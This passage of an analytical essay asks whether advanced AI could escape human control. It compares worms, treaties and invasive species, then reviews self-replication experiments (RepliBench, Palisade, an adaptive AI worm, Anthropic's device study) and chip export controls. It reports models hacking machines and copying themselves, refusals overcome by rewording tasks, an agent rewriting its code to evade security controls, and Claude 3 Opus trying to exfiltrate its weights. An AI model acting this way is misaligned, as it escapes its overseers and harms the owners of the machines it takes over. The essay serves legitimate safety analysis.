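Conficker appeared twenty years later and infected millions of Windows computers. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many owners hadn't installed it, and the worm did little that they would notice. Every day, infected computers checked for new instructions at 250 internet addresses that the worm calculated from the date. A group of companies and researchers worked out the calculation and registered the addresses before the worm's creators could.

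In March 2009 Conficker's creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, of which each infected machine tried 500. Each machine had a one percent chance of trying any given address, so registering a single address would let the creators send new instructions to about 50,000 of the five million infected machines that day. The defenders therefore had to block nearly all of the addresses, with help from the organisations that run about 110 top-level domains, most of them national. The creators also let infected machines pass updates directly to each other. They made little use of their network, but ten years later hundreds of thousands of computers still had the worm.

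Conficker was harder to remove than the Morris worm because it was quieter and its creators worked against the defenders. That opposition makes it a better precedent for escaped AI than most viruses are, but a discouraging one, because Conficker's creators took weeks to respond and an AI agent that could change its own methods might take minutes. Removal also depended on people with little at stake, since the repair was free but the owners of infected computers had no strong reason to install it.

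### Why the ozone treaty worked and climate treaties have struggled

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once cooled most refrigerators and propelled most aerosol sprays. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it shields people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs. Every country has since ratified it, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

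A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could develop substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer members later paid poorer ones to switch. But the United States had a reason to act even if nobody else did. Suppose restraint costs a country $c$ and brings the whole world a benefit $b$, of which the country itself receives a share $s$. Acting alone pays if

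$$sb > c,$$

whereas the world gains whenever $b > c$. In the 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion, and that even acting alone would bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer. That is some 65 times the cost. By contrast, a country that receives 2 percent of the benefit from its own cuts in carbon dioxide gains by acting alone only if the world's benefit is more than 50 times the cost.

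Ignorance explains little of the delay in acting on climate change. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, notes that scientists have understood the basic mechanism for over a century, and had confirmed its potential importance two or three decades before politicians took up the issue. He blames most of the later controversy on interests that opposed controls. Fossil fuels still supply about four fifths of the world's energy, so limiting their use costs far more than replacing the gas in refrigerators.

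The ozone treaty also depends on people checking that others comply. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there acted. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a warning from the World Meteorological Organization that the network for tracking the ozone layer is shrinking.

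Even a successful treaty can look like a failure in a single year. According to ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), unusual weather caused the 2026 hole to reach 10.5 million square miles, a year after one of the smallest holes since 1992. Scientists estimate that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine and similar chemicals were still at their 2000 peak, and they expect the hole to recover by the 2070s. One good or bad year of AI incidents could be just as misleading about whether efforts to control AI are working.

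### Could not, or would not pay

Rabbits and fossil fuels are both failures in the table, but for different reasons. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Victoria, released about two dozen wild rabbits for hunting. Their descendants spread across most of Australia within fifty years. Western Australia built a fence more than 1,800 kilometres long, but rabbits got past it before workers finished it. In 1950 scientists released the myxoma virus, which at first killed nearly every rabbit it infected, but the rabbits evolved resistance and milder strains of the virus took over. In 1995 a second virus escaped from an island where scientists were testing it in quarantine, and it killed a great many rabbits but not all of them.

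One way to tell whether people could not control something or would not pay to control it is to look at whether those who made a serious effort succeeded. Australians paid for several attempts to stop the spread of rabbits and mostly failed, but countries that paid to replace fossil fuels often succeeded. France moved most of its electricity to nuclear power in about fifteen years, and Britain closed its last coal power station in 2024.

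The distinction isn't sharp, because some things that seem impossible might be possible with enough money. Australia cleared rabbits from Macquarie Island, which covers about 128 square kilometres, for about A$25 million. At the same price per square kilometre, clearing all of Australia would cost about A$1.5 trillion, if it could be done at all.

People may also focus on preventing the wrong harms. Parson cites estimates that pollution from American coal power stations killed 13,200 people in 2010, and that deaths from the Chernobyl accident will eventually total about 4,000. On those figures, the United States could have replaced its coal plants with Soviet reactors, had three Chernobyls a year, and still had fewer deaths. A nuclear accident is frightening and has an obvious culprit, so governments regulate reactors much more strictly than their death toll alone would justify.

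Claims that AI is uncontrollable often confuse a failure to use safeguards with an AI getting past them. If a company skips an affordable safeguard to release a product sooner and its agent then breaks into another company's computers, that is evidence about the company, not about the limits of control, because the agent didn't get past a safeguard that was in place. The difference matters because a law or a fine can help when companies skip safeguards but may be useless when an agent can get past them.

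### Steering before the effects are known

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and other technologies depend on it that change is slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but they could not have foreseen smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. Australia's rabbits presented a similar difficulty. In 1859 there were only two dozen of them and anyone with a gun could have stopped them, but hardly anyone saw a reason to.

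Collingridge thought predicting a technology's effects was hopeless, so he recommended decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and reverse it cheaply. Croy objects that choosing such decisions also requires prediction, because being able to correct mistakes costs money. Nobody in 1908 could have said what it would cost to monitor air pollution from cars or whether it was worth it. He concludes that developers should include some easily corrected options among those they pursue, and that how much people can know about a technology's effects is a matter of degree. For example, the effects of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to predict than those of a car in 1908.

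Parson thinks the record of the past few decades refutes the strongest version of the dilemma. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways, such as producing smoke, and regulators then know what to do. They usually start late but catch up, which is good enough unless the damage is sudden or irreversible. He finds that people do worse when a technology causes harm in a new way, when the harm depends on how people choose to use it, or when one name covers many different things. He puts AI in this last group. A rule written for "AI" could burden spam filters and miss the systems that worry people.

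Biologists once tried to act early. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The following February, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its estimated danger, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US government turned the agreement into rules for the research it funded, and relaxed them as the experiments went on without harm. This approach was close to what Collingridge would recommend a few years later.

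According to Parson, it helped that public agencies paid for much of the research and that the researchers formed a small, close community. He admits the outcome could also have been luck. Many biologists now favour a third possibility, that the experiments were never very dangerous. If they are right, Asilomar shows that scientists can agree to pause when a pause delays their work by only months, but not that pausing prevented a disaster.

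The restraint on editing human embryos has lasted longer. Hunt (2026) reports in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* that 70 countries ban genetic changes that children would pass on. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui made such changes anyway, and most of the world found out only in 2018, when he announced the birth of twin girls. He went to prison for three years.

Newer methods can change a single letter of DNA and appear more precise, which weakens the argument that the procedure is too dangerous. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes two American companies working on embryo editing, although using edited embryos to make babies is still illegal in the United States. The head of one company says hundreds of millions of people have inherited diseases of the kind she wants to prevent. As editing gets better, families with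 such diseases lose more by waiting. The same could happen with AI, because the more a system can do for people, the more they lose by holding it back.

### Whether AI is going feral

In *Is AI becoming feral?*, the Oxford researchers Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez use "feral" for something once tame that slipped out of control and became worse than wild, like the imported goats that stripped islands of their plants. They also apply the word to printing. Gutenberg wanted to replace handwritten books, but within decades cheap pamphlets were spreading Martin Luther's attacks on the Church. King James I later commissioned an English Bible under royal and Church oversight, which they see as a partial taming. They warn that trying to control a feral system can make it more dangerous, but think that people who recognise the problem early may be able to stop it. Like Collingridge, they favour measures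 that people can monitor and reverse.

Unlike "virus", the word "feral" conveys that people build AI to be useful and may lose control of it later. However, Ravetz and colleagues give no test for telling a feral technology from one that has merely surprised its inventors. Printing, for example, spread beyond the purposes of its early users, and most people are now glad that it did.

Their goat example is also more encouraging than they suggest. By 2006, hunters had removed about 79,000 feral goats from Santiago Island in the Galápagos. To find the last ones, they released goats with radio collars, which joined the remaining herds and revealed their positions. The method worked partly because the goats didn't understand what the collars were for, and a system that could understand such a trap would be much harder to remove.

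### What each side should expect to see

The features in the table raise four questions about AI that researchers can investigate without any analogy. The predictions below are inferences from each side's arguments, not forecasts that particular people have endorsed. A "pessimist" here is someone who thinks people won't be able to control advanced AI.

| Question | The pessimist should expect | The optimist should expect |
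|---|---|---|
| Does it spread unaided? | Agents copy themselves to defended computers, the copies go on to make more, and some survive efforts to remove them | Copying works mainly on machines with planted weaknesses, and chains soon die out for lack of hardware or money |
| Can people withhold its inputs? | Abilities that needed a large data centre soon run on cheap hardware, and export controls or secrecy gain only months | The strongest systems keep needing large numbers of chips that inspectors can count, and limits delay rivals by years |
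| Does it work against its operators? | More capable models disobey or deceive more often, or do so mainly when they seem to be unobserved | Disobedience per task falls from one model to the next, in real use as well as in tests |
| Do people catch failures in time to reverse them? | Operators learn of incidents late, often from the victims, and the damage becomes harder to repair | Operators' own monitoring catches most failures within minutes or hours, and they can undo the damage |

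Some observations would favour neither side. If no AI system has ever escaped, that might be because containment works or because no system has tried yet. Trends will usually be more informative than single incidents, provided researchers count the same thing each year. The answers could also differ between questions. If AI spread easily but never worked against its operators, it would call for much the same defences as an ordinary computer worm.

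## Can an AI system spread and survive without its operators?

To spread the way a virus does, an AI model has to get control of a computer, copy its weights there, start running, and last long enough to repeat the process. It could fail at any step, or it might never try. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes a model's ability to copy itself from its inclination to do so. Most experiments measure ability, because researchers tell the model to copy itself and see how far it gets. The results matter even if no model is inclined to spread, since a criminal could give one the same instructions.

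### Testing each step separately

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, released in April 2025, tests AI agents on 20 kinds of task they might need to perform to spread across the internet. In one, the agent must sign up for a cloud computing account and pass simulated email and text message checks. In others, it tries to steal model weights from a protected server, forge an identity photo, or install a copy of itself that can make another copy.

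The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task, and on nine of them in their hardest versions. This standard is easier to meet than it may sound. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in ten is

$$1-(1-p)^{10},$$

which passes one half when $p$ is only about 0.07. An agent might well get ten tries at opening an account. But if its first attempt to steal the weights sets off an alarm, it may not get another.

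The models failed completely at forging identity photos. They also had trouble getting past realistic protections around the weights and setting up agents that would keep running. Black, Stickland and colleagues, who built the tests, concluded that the models did "not currently pose a credible threat of self-replication" but were improving rapidly. The scores may understate the models' abilities, because some models identified the test as a simulation and refused to continue.

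If these tests show that a model can't do one of the necessary steps, it probably can't spread. But passing them all doesn't prove that it can, because a model that can do each step separately might still fail to do them in sequence.

Air and colleagues cite later Institute figures showing that success at self-replication tasks rose from about 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. The Institute saw no model try to copy itself spontaneously, but Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues created conditions in which one did try. They trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights out in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent without that training.

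### Making copies that make copies

In an experiment for the research group Palisade, Air and colleagues tested the steps together. In each run, they told an agent on one computer to break into a second and install a working AI model there. The second computer ran a web application with a deliberate flaw that the agent had to find. A run counted as a success if the new copy responded to requests. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused to take part. Qwen is a family of open-weight models, and the number before the "B" is the number of weights in billions.

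| Model | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 16 | 33% |

Claude's success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent in nine months, and an outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* called this rise the new part. But almost all of the improvement was in installing the copy. Opus 4 already took full control of the target in all 36 runs, then usually failed to get the model working. The targets were so easy to break into that the experiment is weak evidence on whether newer models are better at breaking into defended machines.

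Also, only the Qwen models made true copies of themselves. The Claude and GPT models can't access their own weights, which stay on their developers' servers, so Air and colleagues had them install Qwen3.5-122B instead. An Opus agent that does this leaves behind a weaker model, which would then succeed at Qwen's rate rather than Opus's.

Refusals greatly lowered some of the success rates. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 15 percent of all runs. But refusals would do little to stop a determined person using an open-weight model. The Qwen models refused inconsistently and often stopped refusing when the researchers described the task differently, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

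Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a computer in Canada and left it alone. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made one in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The researchers stopped the chain there, after 2 hours and 41 minutes. The chain shows that copies can make further copies, but not that they usually would. If each step had an independent 33 percent chance of success, only about one chain in 28 would complete all three steps at the first try.

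Each target had one simple flaw and no active defences, and no agent had to search for a target. Air and colleagues think that finding machines with both a usable flaw and suitable chips would probably be the main obstacle on the real internet, but they did not test this.

### A worm that ran for a week

Older computer worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so owners can stop them by fixing the flaws they exploit. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses an open-weight model to devise a separate attack for each machine. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that included Windows and Linux servers and small connected devices.

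On average, the worm took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. Copying continued for about five generations on average and seven at most. Only 44 percent of attempts to break in succeeded. The others usually failed because the model had chosen a suitable attack but made mistakes in the code. Other copies could then try the same machine again, and later attacks often succeeded where earlier ones had failed. Even so, after a week the worm had still not taken control of about ten of the 33 machines.

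The worm could also use flaws that were unknown when its model was trained. The researchers gave it public descriptions of flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, and it took full control of vulnerable machines in 41 of 67 attempts. This makes installing fixes promptly a weaker defence than it was against earlier worms. When the WannaCry worm disrupted British hospitals in 2017, a fix for the flaw it used had been available for about two months. An AI worm could start using a new flaw within days, before most organisations had installed the fix.

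But Guan and colleagues had given every machine at least one weakness, and none had antivirus software or anyone defending it. They didn't design the worm to hide, because they didn't want to make it more dangerous. They also gave it ready-made tools for installing copies of its software.

In the main runs, the worm's copies used a model running on a shared group of chips that the researchers provided. In a separate test, the worm also had to install and run the model on a captured machine, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

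### How many attempts a copy needs

The reproduction number $R$, the average number of new copies that each copy makes, decides whether an outbreak can keep growing. If a copy makes $n$ attempts before someone removes it, and each succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$R = np.$$

At Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of 33 percent, a copy needs four attempts to bring $R$ above one, since three give 0.99 and four give 1.32. At 6 percent, it needs 17. When $R$ is only slightly above one, an outbreak can still die out by chance. With four attempts per copy at 33 percent, an outbreak that starts from a single copy would do so about 45 percent of the time.

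It looks easy for an AI system to make this many attempts. Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so four attempts would take two to four hours. They cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder.

The calculation assumes, however, that a copy always has another easy target within reach. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand of the machines it tries has suitable chips and a flaw it can use. If each try takes an hour, a copy that lasts ten days makes 240 tries, and $R$ is 0.08. If it can rule out an unsuitable machine in a minute and spends an hour only on the suitable ones, $R$ is about 4.5. The outcome depends on the share of suitable machines and the time it takes to find one, and nobody has measured either.

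Palisade's public simulator leaves out this difficulty. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that with unlimited targets and Opus's success rate, the simulator produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, a figure the researchers call an upper limit. At that pace, the number of copies doubles about every 53 minutes and would reach about 170 million after another twelve hours, but companies have shipped only millions of the kinds of chip that Guan and colleagues used.

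The week-long worm runs don't give a value for $R$ either. Each captured machine got the worm from exactly one other machine, so the 21.4 machines, counting the one where it started, produced 20.4 new copies, an average of 0.95 each. This average would have been below one even if the worm had captured the entire network, because a network of 33 machines soon runs out of new targets. A useful estimate of $R$ has to come from the early generations, while targets are still plentiful.

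Neither experiment measures $\theta$, the share of copying that happens before anyone can notice and respond, because nobody was trying to catch the copies. The ten-day figure may also be a poor guide to how long an AI copy would last, since it covers intruders in general, including people who quietly steal files. A copy that took over somebody's expensive chips might be noticed sooner.

Researchers could get better estimates by releasing agents on a replica of a real company's network, with its usual mix of patched and unpatched machines, and counting how many new copies each one made in the first few generations. If the company's security staff didn't know when the test would begin, the time they took to find each copy would give an estimate of $\theta$. Researchers could also survey the internet to estimate how many machines have both a known flaw and enough computing power. The AI Security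 Institute has said that it wants complete tests in realistic security environments, but that the complexity of real systems makes them hard to build.

Like a virus, an AI system can make copies of itself that make further copies. No one yet knows whether the copies could spread fast enough to cause an outbreak among defended computers.

### Where a copy could run

The most capable models are the hardest to find hardware for. Qwen3.6-27B needs only one high-end data centre chip, and Qwen3.5-122B runs on two. GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model, takes up more than a terabyte, so it would need at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights.

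An escaped model could rent chips if it had money. Air and colleagues put the price of the single chip needed to run a copy of Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, so each copy would have to earn or steal $24 to $48 a day. Ten thousand copies would cost at least $240,000 a day. Cloud companies may also ask for proof of identity, which the models in RepliBench could not fake.

Guan and colleagues designed their worm so that not every captured machine needs a chip that can run the model. A device that is too weak runs only the worm's other software and sends its requests to a captured machine with a suitable chip. This lets the worm spread through ordinary computers and small devices. The few machines with suitable chips become a weak point, although if defenders find one, the rest of those machines can take over its work.

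The alternative is a model small enough to run on household devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from Anthropic, estimate that small models may be only months away from copying themselves across devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. Nobody could shut down all the copies from one central point. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double in days, which is slow for a computer worm. But if it doubled every three days and nothing stopped it, one copy would become a million in about two months.

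In the experiments reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat*, no small model spread without help. GLM-5.2 spread through all eight machines of a simplified network in four of five trials and reached seven in the other, but it ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model. No other open-weight model tested could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

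In another experiment, the Anthropic researchers ran a medium-sized model across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so writing 500 words would take about half an hour. Models small enough to fit on these devices make too many mistakes to copy themselves reliably.

Zhou and Freeman calculate that if small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2's ability at this task by the end of 2026. That is an extrapolation, and matching GLM-5.2 in a simplified test would not prove that a small model could spread between real homes. It would have many devices to try, though. 24 Chasa's *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса* reports that the study compares a self-spreading AI system with Kimwolf, an existing network of more than two million hijacked devices, most of them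 television boxes. At 15 boxes per copy, that many devices could run about 130,000 copies.

The same article reports that success rose from 45 percent to between 61 and 84 percent when the researchers gave new copies a record of what earlier copies had done. So although a model's copies would not mutate as viruses do, they could still become better at spreading by passing on notes. In Guan and colleagues' experiments, the agent sometimes rewrote its own code to get past security controls without being told to.

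### What defenders can notice and repair

Copying a model is hard to hide. Qwen3.5-122B's weights take up about 119 gigabytes, and an owner might notice the transfer. According to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*, the Anthropic study describes a trade-off between how fast an AI worm spreads and how well it hides. Staff at a data centre that runs AI, however, might not find large transfers and busy chips suspicious.

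Google's security analysts have seen a similar trade-off in the AI tools that criminals already use. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that these tools are fast but leave traces that make them easier to catch. The analysts expect the tools to become stealthier.

Defenders can use AI as well. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and repair weaknesses. A company that did this on its own network would have an advantage over an attacker, because it could give the worm full access to every machine and wouldn't need to hide it. AI can also make defenders' work harder. In October 2026, programmers repaired two flaws in PHP, a language that many websites use. Hundreds of attack programs that didn't work then appeared online, and security experts had to check each one.

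Finding a flaw also protects machines only if their owners install the fix, as the Conficker worm showed. In 2026, ordinary malware called PoeLLM infected more than 3,400 servers, most of which seemed to be running vulnerable versions of AI software. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* reports that the malware most likely got into one of its main targets through a flaw for which a fix had been available since April. These servers are the best evidence that an AI worm would find vulnerable AI machines on the internet. But some of the software only passes requests to models elsewhere, so many of the servers may not have had chips that could run a model.

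### Looking for a case outside the laboratory

By December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that an AI model had copied itself onto other people's computers and kept spreading. TecnoAndroid's November article *Worm AI, i test mostrano malware che si adattano come un polpo* described AI worms as experimental and not yet observed in the field. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that July, but breaking in is only one of the steps needed to spread this way.

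The closest known case is a criminal operation that Google described in November 2026. Google's analysts found an exposed server that held data stolen from victims and a system called exploit_agent, which used several AI models. When the makers of a popular web application announced a fix, the system compared the old and new code to find the flaw, wrote an attack and launched it. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate the whole process without a person in the loop. But a person had set up the system, and Google did not report that it had copied itself to victims' machines.

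Criminals have also run AI at other people's expense. In several cases in 2026, they broke into companies' cloud accounts and used the AI services there, sometimes running up more than $100,000 in charges in one day. An escaped AI agent could try to use stolen access in the same way, without a copy of its own weights, but it would then depend on an AI company that could cut it off. In one of these cases, a network of hijacked machines made millions of requests in about 24 hours before someone cancelled the stolen passwords.

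If an AI worm had spread quickly through thousands of companies, someone would probably have noticed by now, because it would have used a lot of computing power that the companies were paying for. A few copies running slowly on neglected machines might have gone unnoticed.

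## Can the inputs to advanced AI be counted and withheld?

Running an AI model takes at least one chip, and training a leading model takes many thousands. Governments might therefore control AI through its chips, much as they limit nuclear weapons by keeping track of uranium and plutonium. This would work only if chips were scarce and easy to count, and if inspectors could learn something from the count about how people were using the chips.

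### How inspectors keep track of uranium

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically almost identical but slightly heavier. An enrichment plant separates the two by turning the uranium into a gas and spinning it in centrifuges, where the heavier form drifts outwards. Each centrifuge changes the mixture very little, so the gas must pass through many in series. Most power stations use uranium with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, but weapon designers prefer more than 90 percent, according to *Weapon–grade Plutonium and Uranium, Tracking*.

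All the uranium-235 that enters a plant has to come out in either the product or the waste. If the waste still contains 0.3 percent, each kilogram of 90 percent uranium therefore requires

$$\frac{90 - 0.3}{0.71 - 0.3} \approx 219$$

kilograms of natural uranium.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a "significant quantity" to judge how much missing nuclear material would matter. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* quotes the agency's definition, which is roughly the amount from which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". A Nuclear Regulatory Commission table gives this as 8 kg of plutonium, which reactors produce, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235). Producing 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90 percent enrichment takes about six tonnes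 of natural uranium.

These quantities allow for losses during manufacturing, but they may still be too high. In a paper on the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's website, researchers from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, repeated their argument that the agency should cut both by a factor of about eight. If they are right, a country could build several bombs from an amount of missing material that the agency counts as enough for one.

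Each member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has to keep its own accounts of nuclear material, as the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) explains. Inspectors then count the fuel rods and containers, measure some of them, and compare the results with the country's figures, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Seals and cameras help them to notice if anyone moves material between visits. For each plant, they want to know

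$$\text{missing} = \text{opening stock} + \text{received} - \text{sent out} - \text{closing stock}.$$

Nuclear plants can rarely account for all their material, because some sticks to pipes and no measurement is exact. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the error could be as much as 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. American plants made about 750 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for military use and never accounted for a few tonnes of it, much of which probably left in their waste. So even nuclear accounting is imprecise, but inspectors at least know what they are looking for and roughly how much of it is dangerous.

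### How chips differ from uranium

Uranium is mined in many countries, while one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the world's most advanced chips. TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and Nvidia dominates chip design. But Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, expect this concentration to be temporary because Chinese companies have strong reasons to catch up. They also cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China.

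Chips are easier to smuggle than plutonium because they give off no detectable radiation. But they have serial numbers, which would help inspectors trace them, and tens of thousands in one place are hard to hide because they need so much electricity and cooling.

Unlike reactor fuel, which is used up, a chip can go on computing for years, so an inspector who counted only new shipments would miss all the chips already in use, including any that had changed hands. But chips fail or become outdated within several years, while half of any stock of plutonium-239 remains after 24,000 years. Cutting off a country's supply of chips would therefore gradually weaken its AI industry, whereas cutting off its supply of plutonium would not get rid of the bombs it already had.

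The biggest difference is in what inspectors can learn. Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use, because a power station does not need bomb-grade uranium. AI, as a general-purpose technology, has no such line. The nuclear line is less clear than they suggest, because enriching uranium to 4.5 percent for a power station takes about three quarters of the work needed to reach 90 percent. But inspectors with the right instrument can measure how enriched the uranium is, while no instrument can show whether a chip is helping to train a harmless model or a dangerous one.

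Inspectors might at least be able to check how much training a company has done. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of a model's weights. A company would hand over a record of its training, and inspectors would rerun small parts of the training to see whether the results matched the snapshots. This could expose a company that had trained a larger model than it admitted, but it would not show what the model could do.

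### Building a model and running a copy

Training a leading model is hard to hide. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimated that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in operation, had a power capacity of about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Satellites can photograph such a site during construction, and the local power company will know about it. A developer could split the training among smaller sites, but it would still need the same chips and roughly as much electricity.

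A finished model is much harder to control, since a capable one may need only a single machine to run, as the experiments with AI worms showed. Unlike stolen plutonium, a stolen model's weights can be copied as many times as the thief likes. The UK's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers who release a model's weights permanently lose the ability to withdraw it or monitor its use. Refusals are a weak safeguard even before anyone trains them away. When the institute tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, but a few repeated attempts overcame the refusals.

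Chips still limit what people can do with a copied model. Someone with one machine can run one copy or a few, while a company with a large data centre can run many at once. Restricting chips could therefore prevent large operations even after the weights were public, but not small ones.

### How long a lead lasts

Controlling the leading developers' chips would control most of what matters if nobody else could catch up with those developers for years. To measure how long catching up takes, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on each day from January to late May 2026 and found the most recent date on which the leading model at the time was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, or six by a stricter standard that requires the open-weight model to have the higher score. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

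Epoch thinks the true lag may be longer. Open-weight models do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones, and companies don't always release their best models.

The UK institute's hacking tests gave similar results. On short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. For most of 2025, open-weight models had lagged by six to ten months.

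The lag may no longer be shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate that the best open-weight model trailed by six to seven months in hacking. Epoch's general measure had also risen slightly, from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months in 2026. But these lags are still only months long, and in August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip caught up with the leaders within a year.

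This supports the pessimist's prediction that abilities would soon spread to cheaper hardware, but it doesn't show that withholding chips has failed. Chinese companies made most of the best open-weight models in Epoch's data, and American export controls are meant to slow those companies down. Without the controls, they might have caught up sooner.

### What export controls cover

For several years, companies based in China needed a licence to buy the most advanced American chips, but apparently not to rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing to Chinese customers over the internet.

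The United States loosened its controls in January 2026 and tightened them in November. The January change came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would judge each application to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China on its merits instead of presuming that it should be refused. In November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tightened the rules on renting computing power. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if they know that the centre will provide a large amount of computing to a company based in China or certain other countries. Most sales to five countries where smuggling is a particular concern, including Malaysia and Singapore, also need a licence.

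American companies are exempt from the licence requirement for those five countries if sellers report monthly how many chips they ship and to whom. These reports resemble a country's nuclear accounts, although knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal who is using it over the internet. Under the new rule, exporters are therefore also expected to find out who owns the data centre's customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule also formally removes an earlier control on exporting model weights, which the government had never enforced.

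The rule defines a large amount of computing as more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. A company can't get around the limit by spreading one training run over several data centres, because the rule counts centres that share work as one.

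Whether 750 chips is a strict limit depends on what a company wants to train. An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second at the precision that developers often use for training. If it achieves 40 percent of that in practice, 750 of them perform $3 \times 10^{17}$ a second. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, took $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which 750 chips could complete in a little over seven months. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is $6.6 \times 10^{25}$, which would take the same chips about seven years. So the limit would seriously hinder a company trying to match the largest training runs, but not a company willing to be somewhat behind. These times exclude the experiments that developers run before the main training run, which can also need a lot of computing.

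### How a fixed limit loosens

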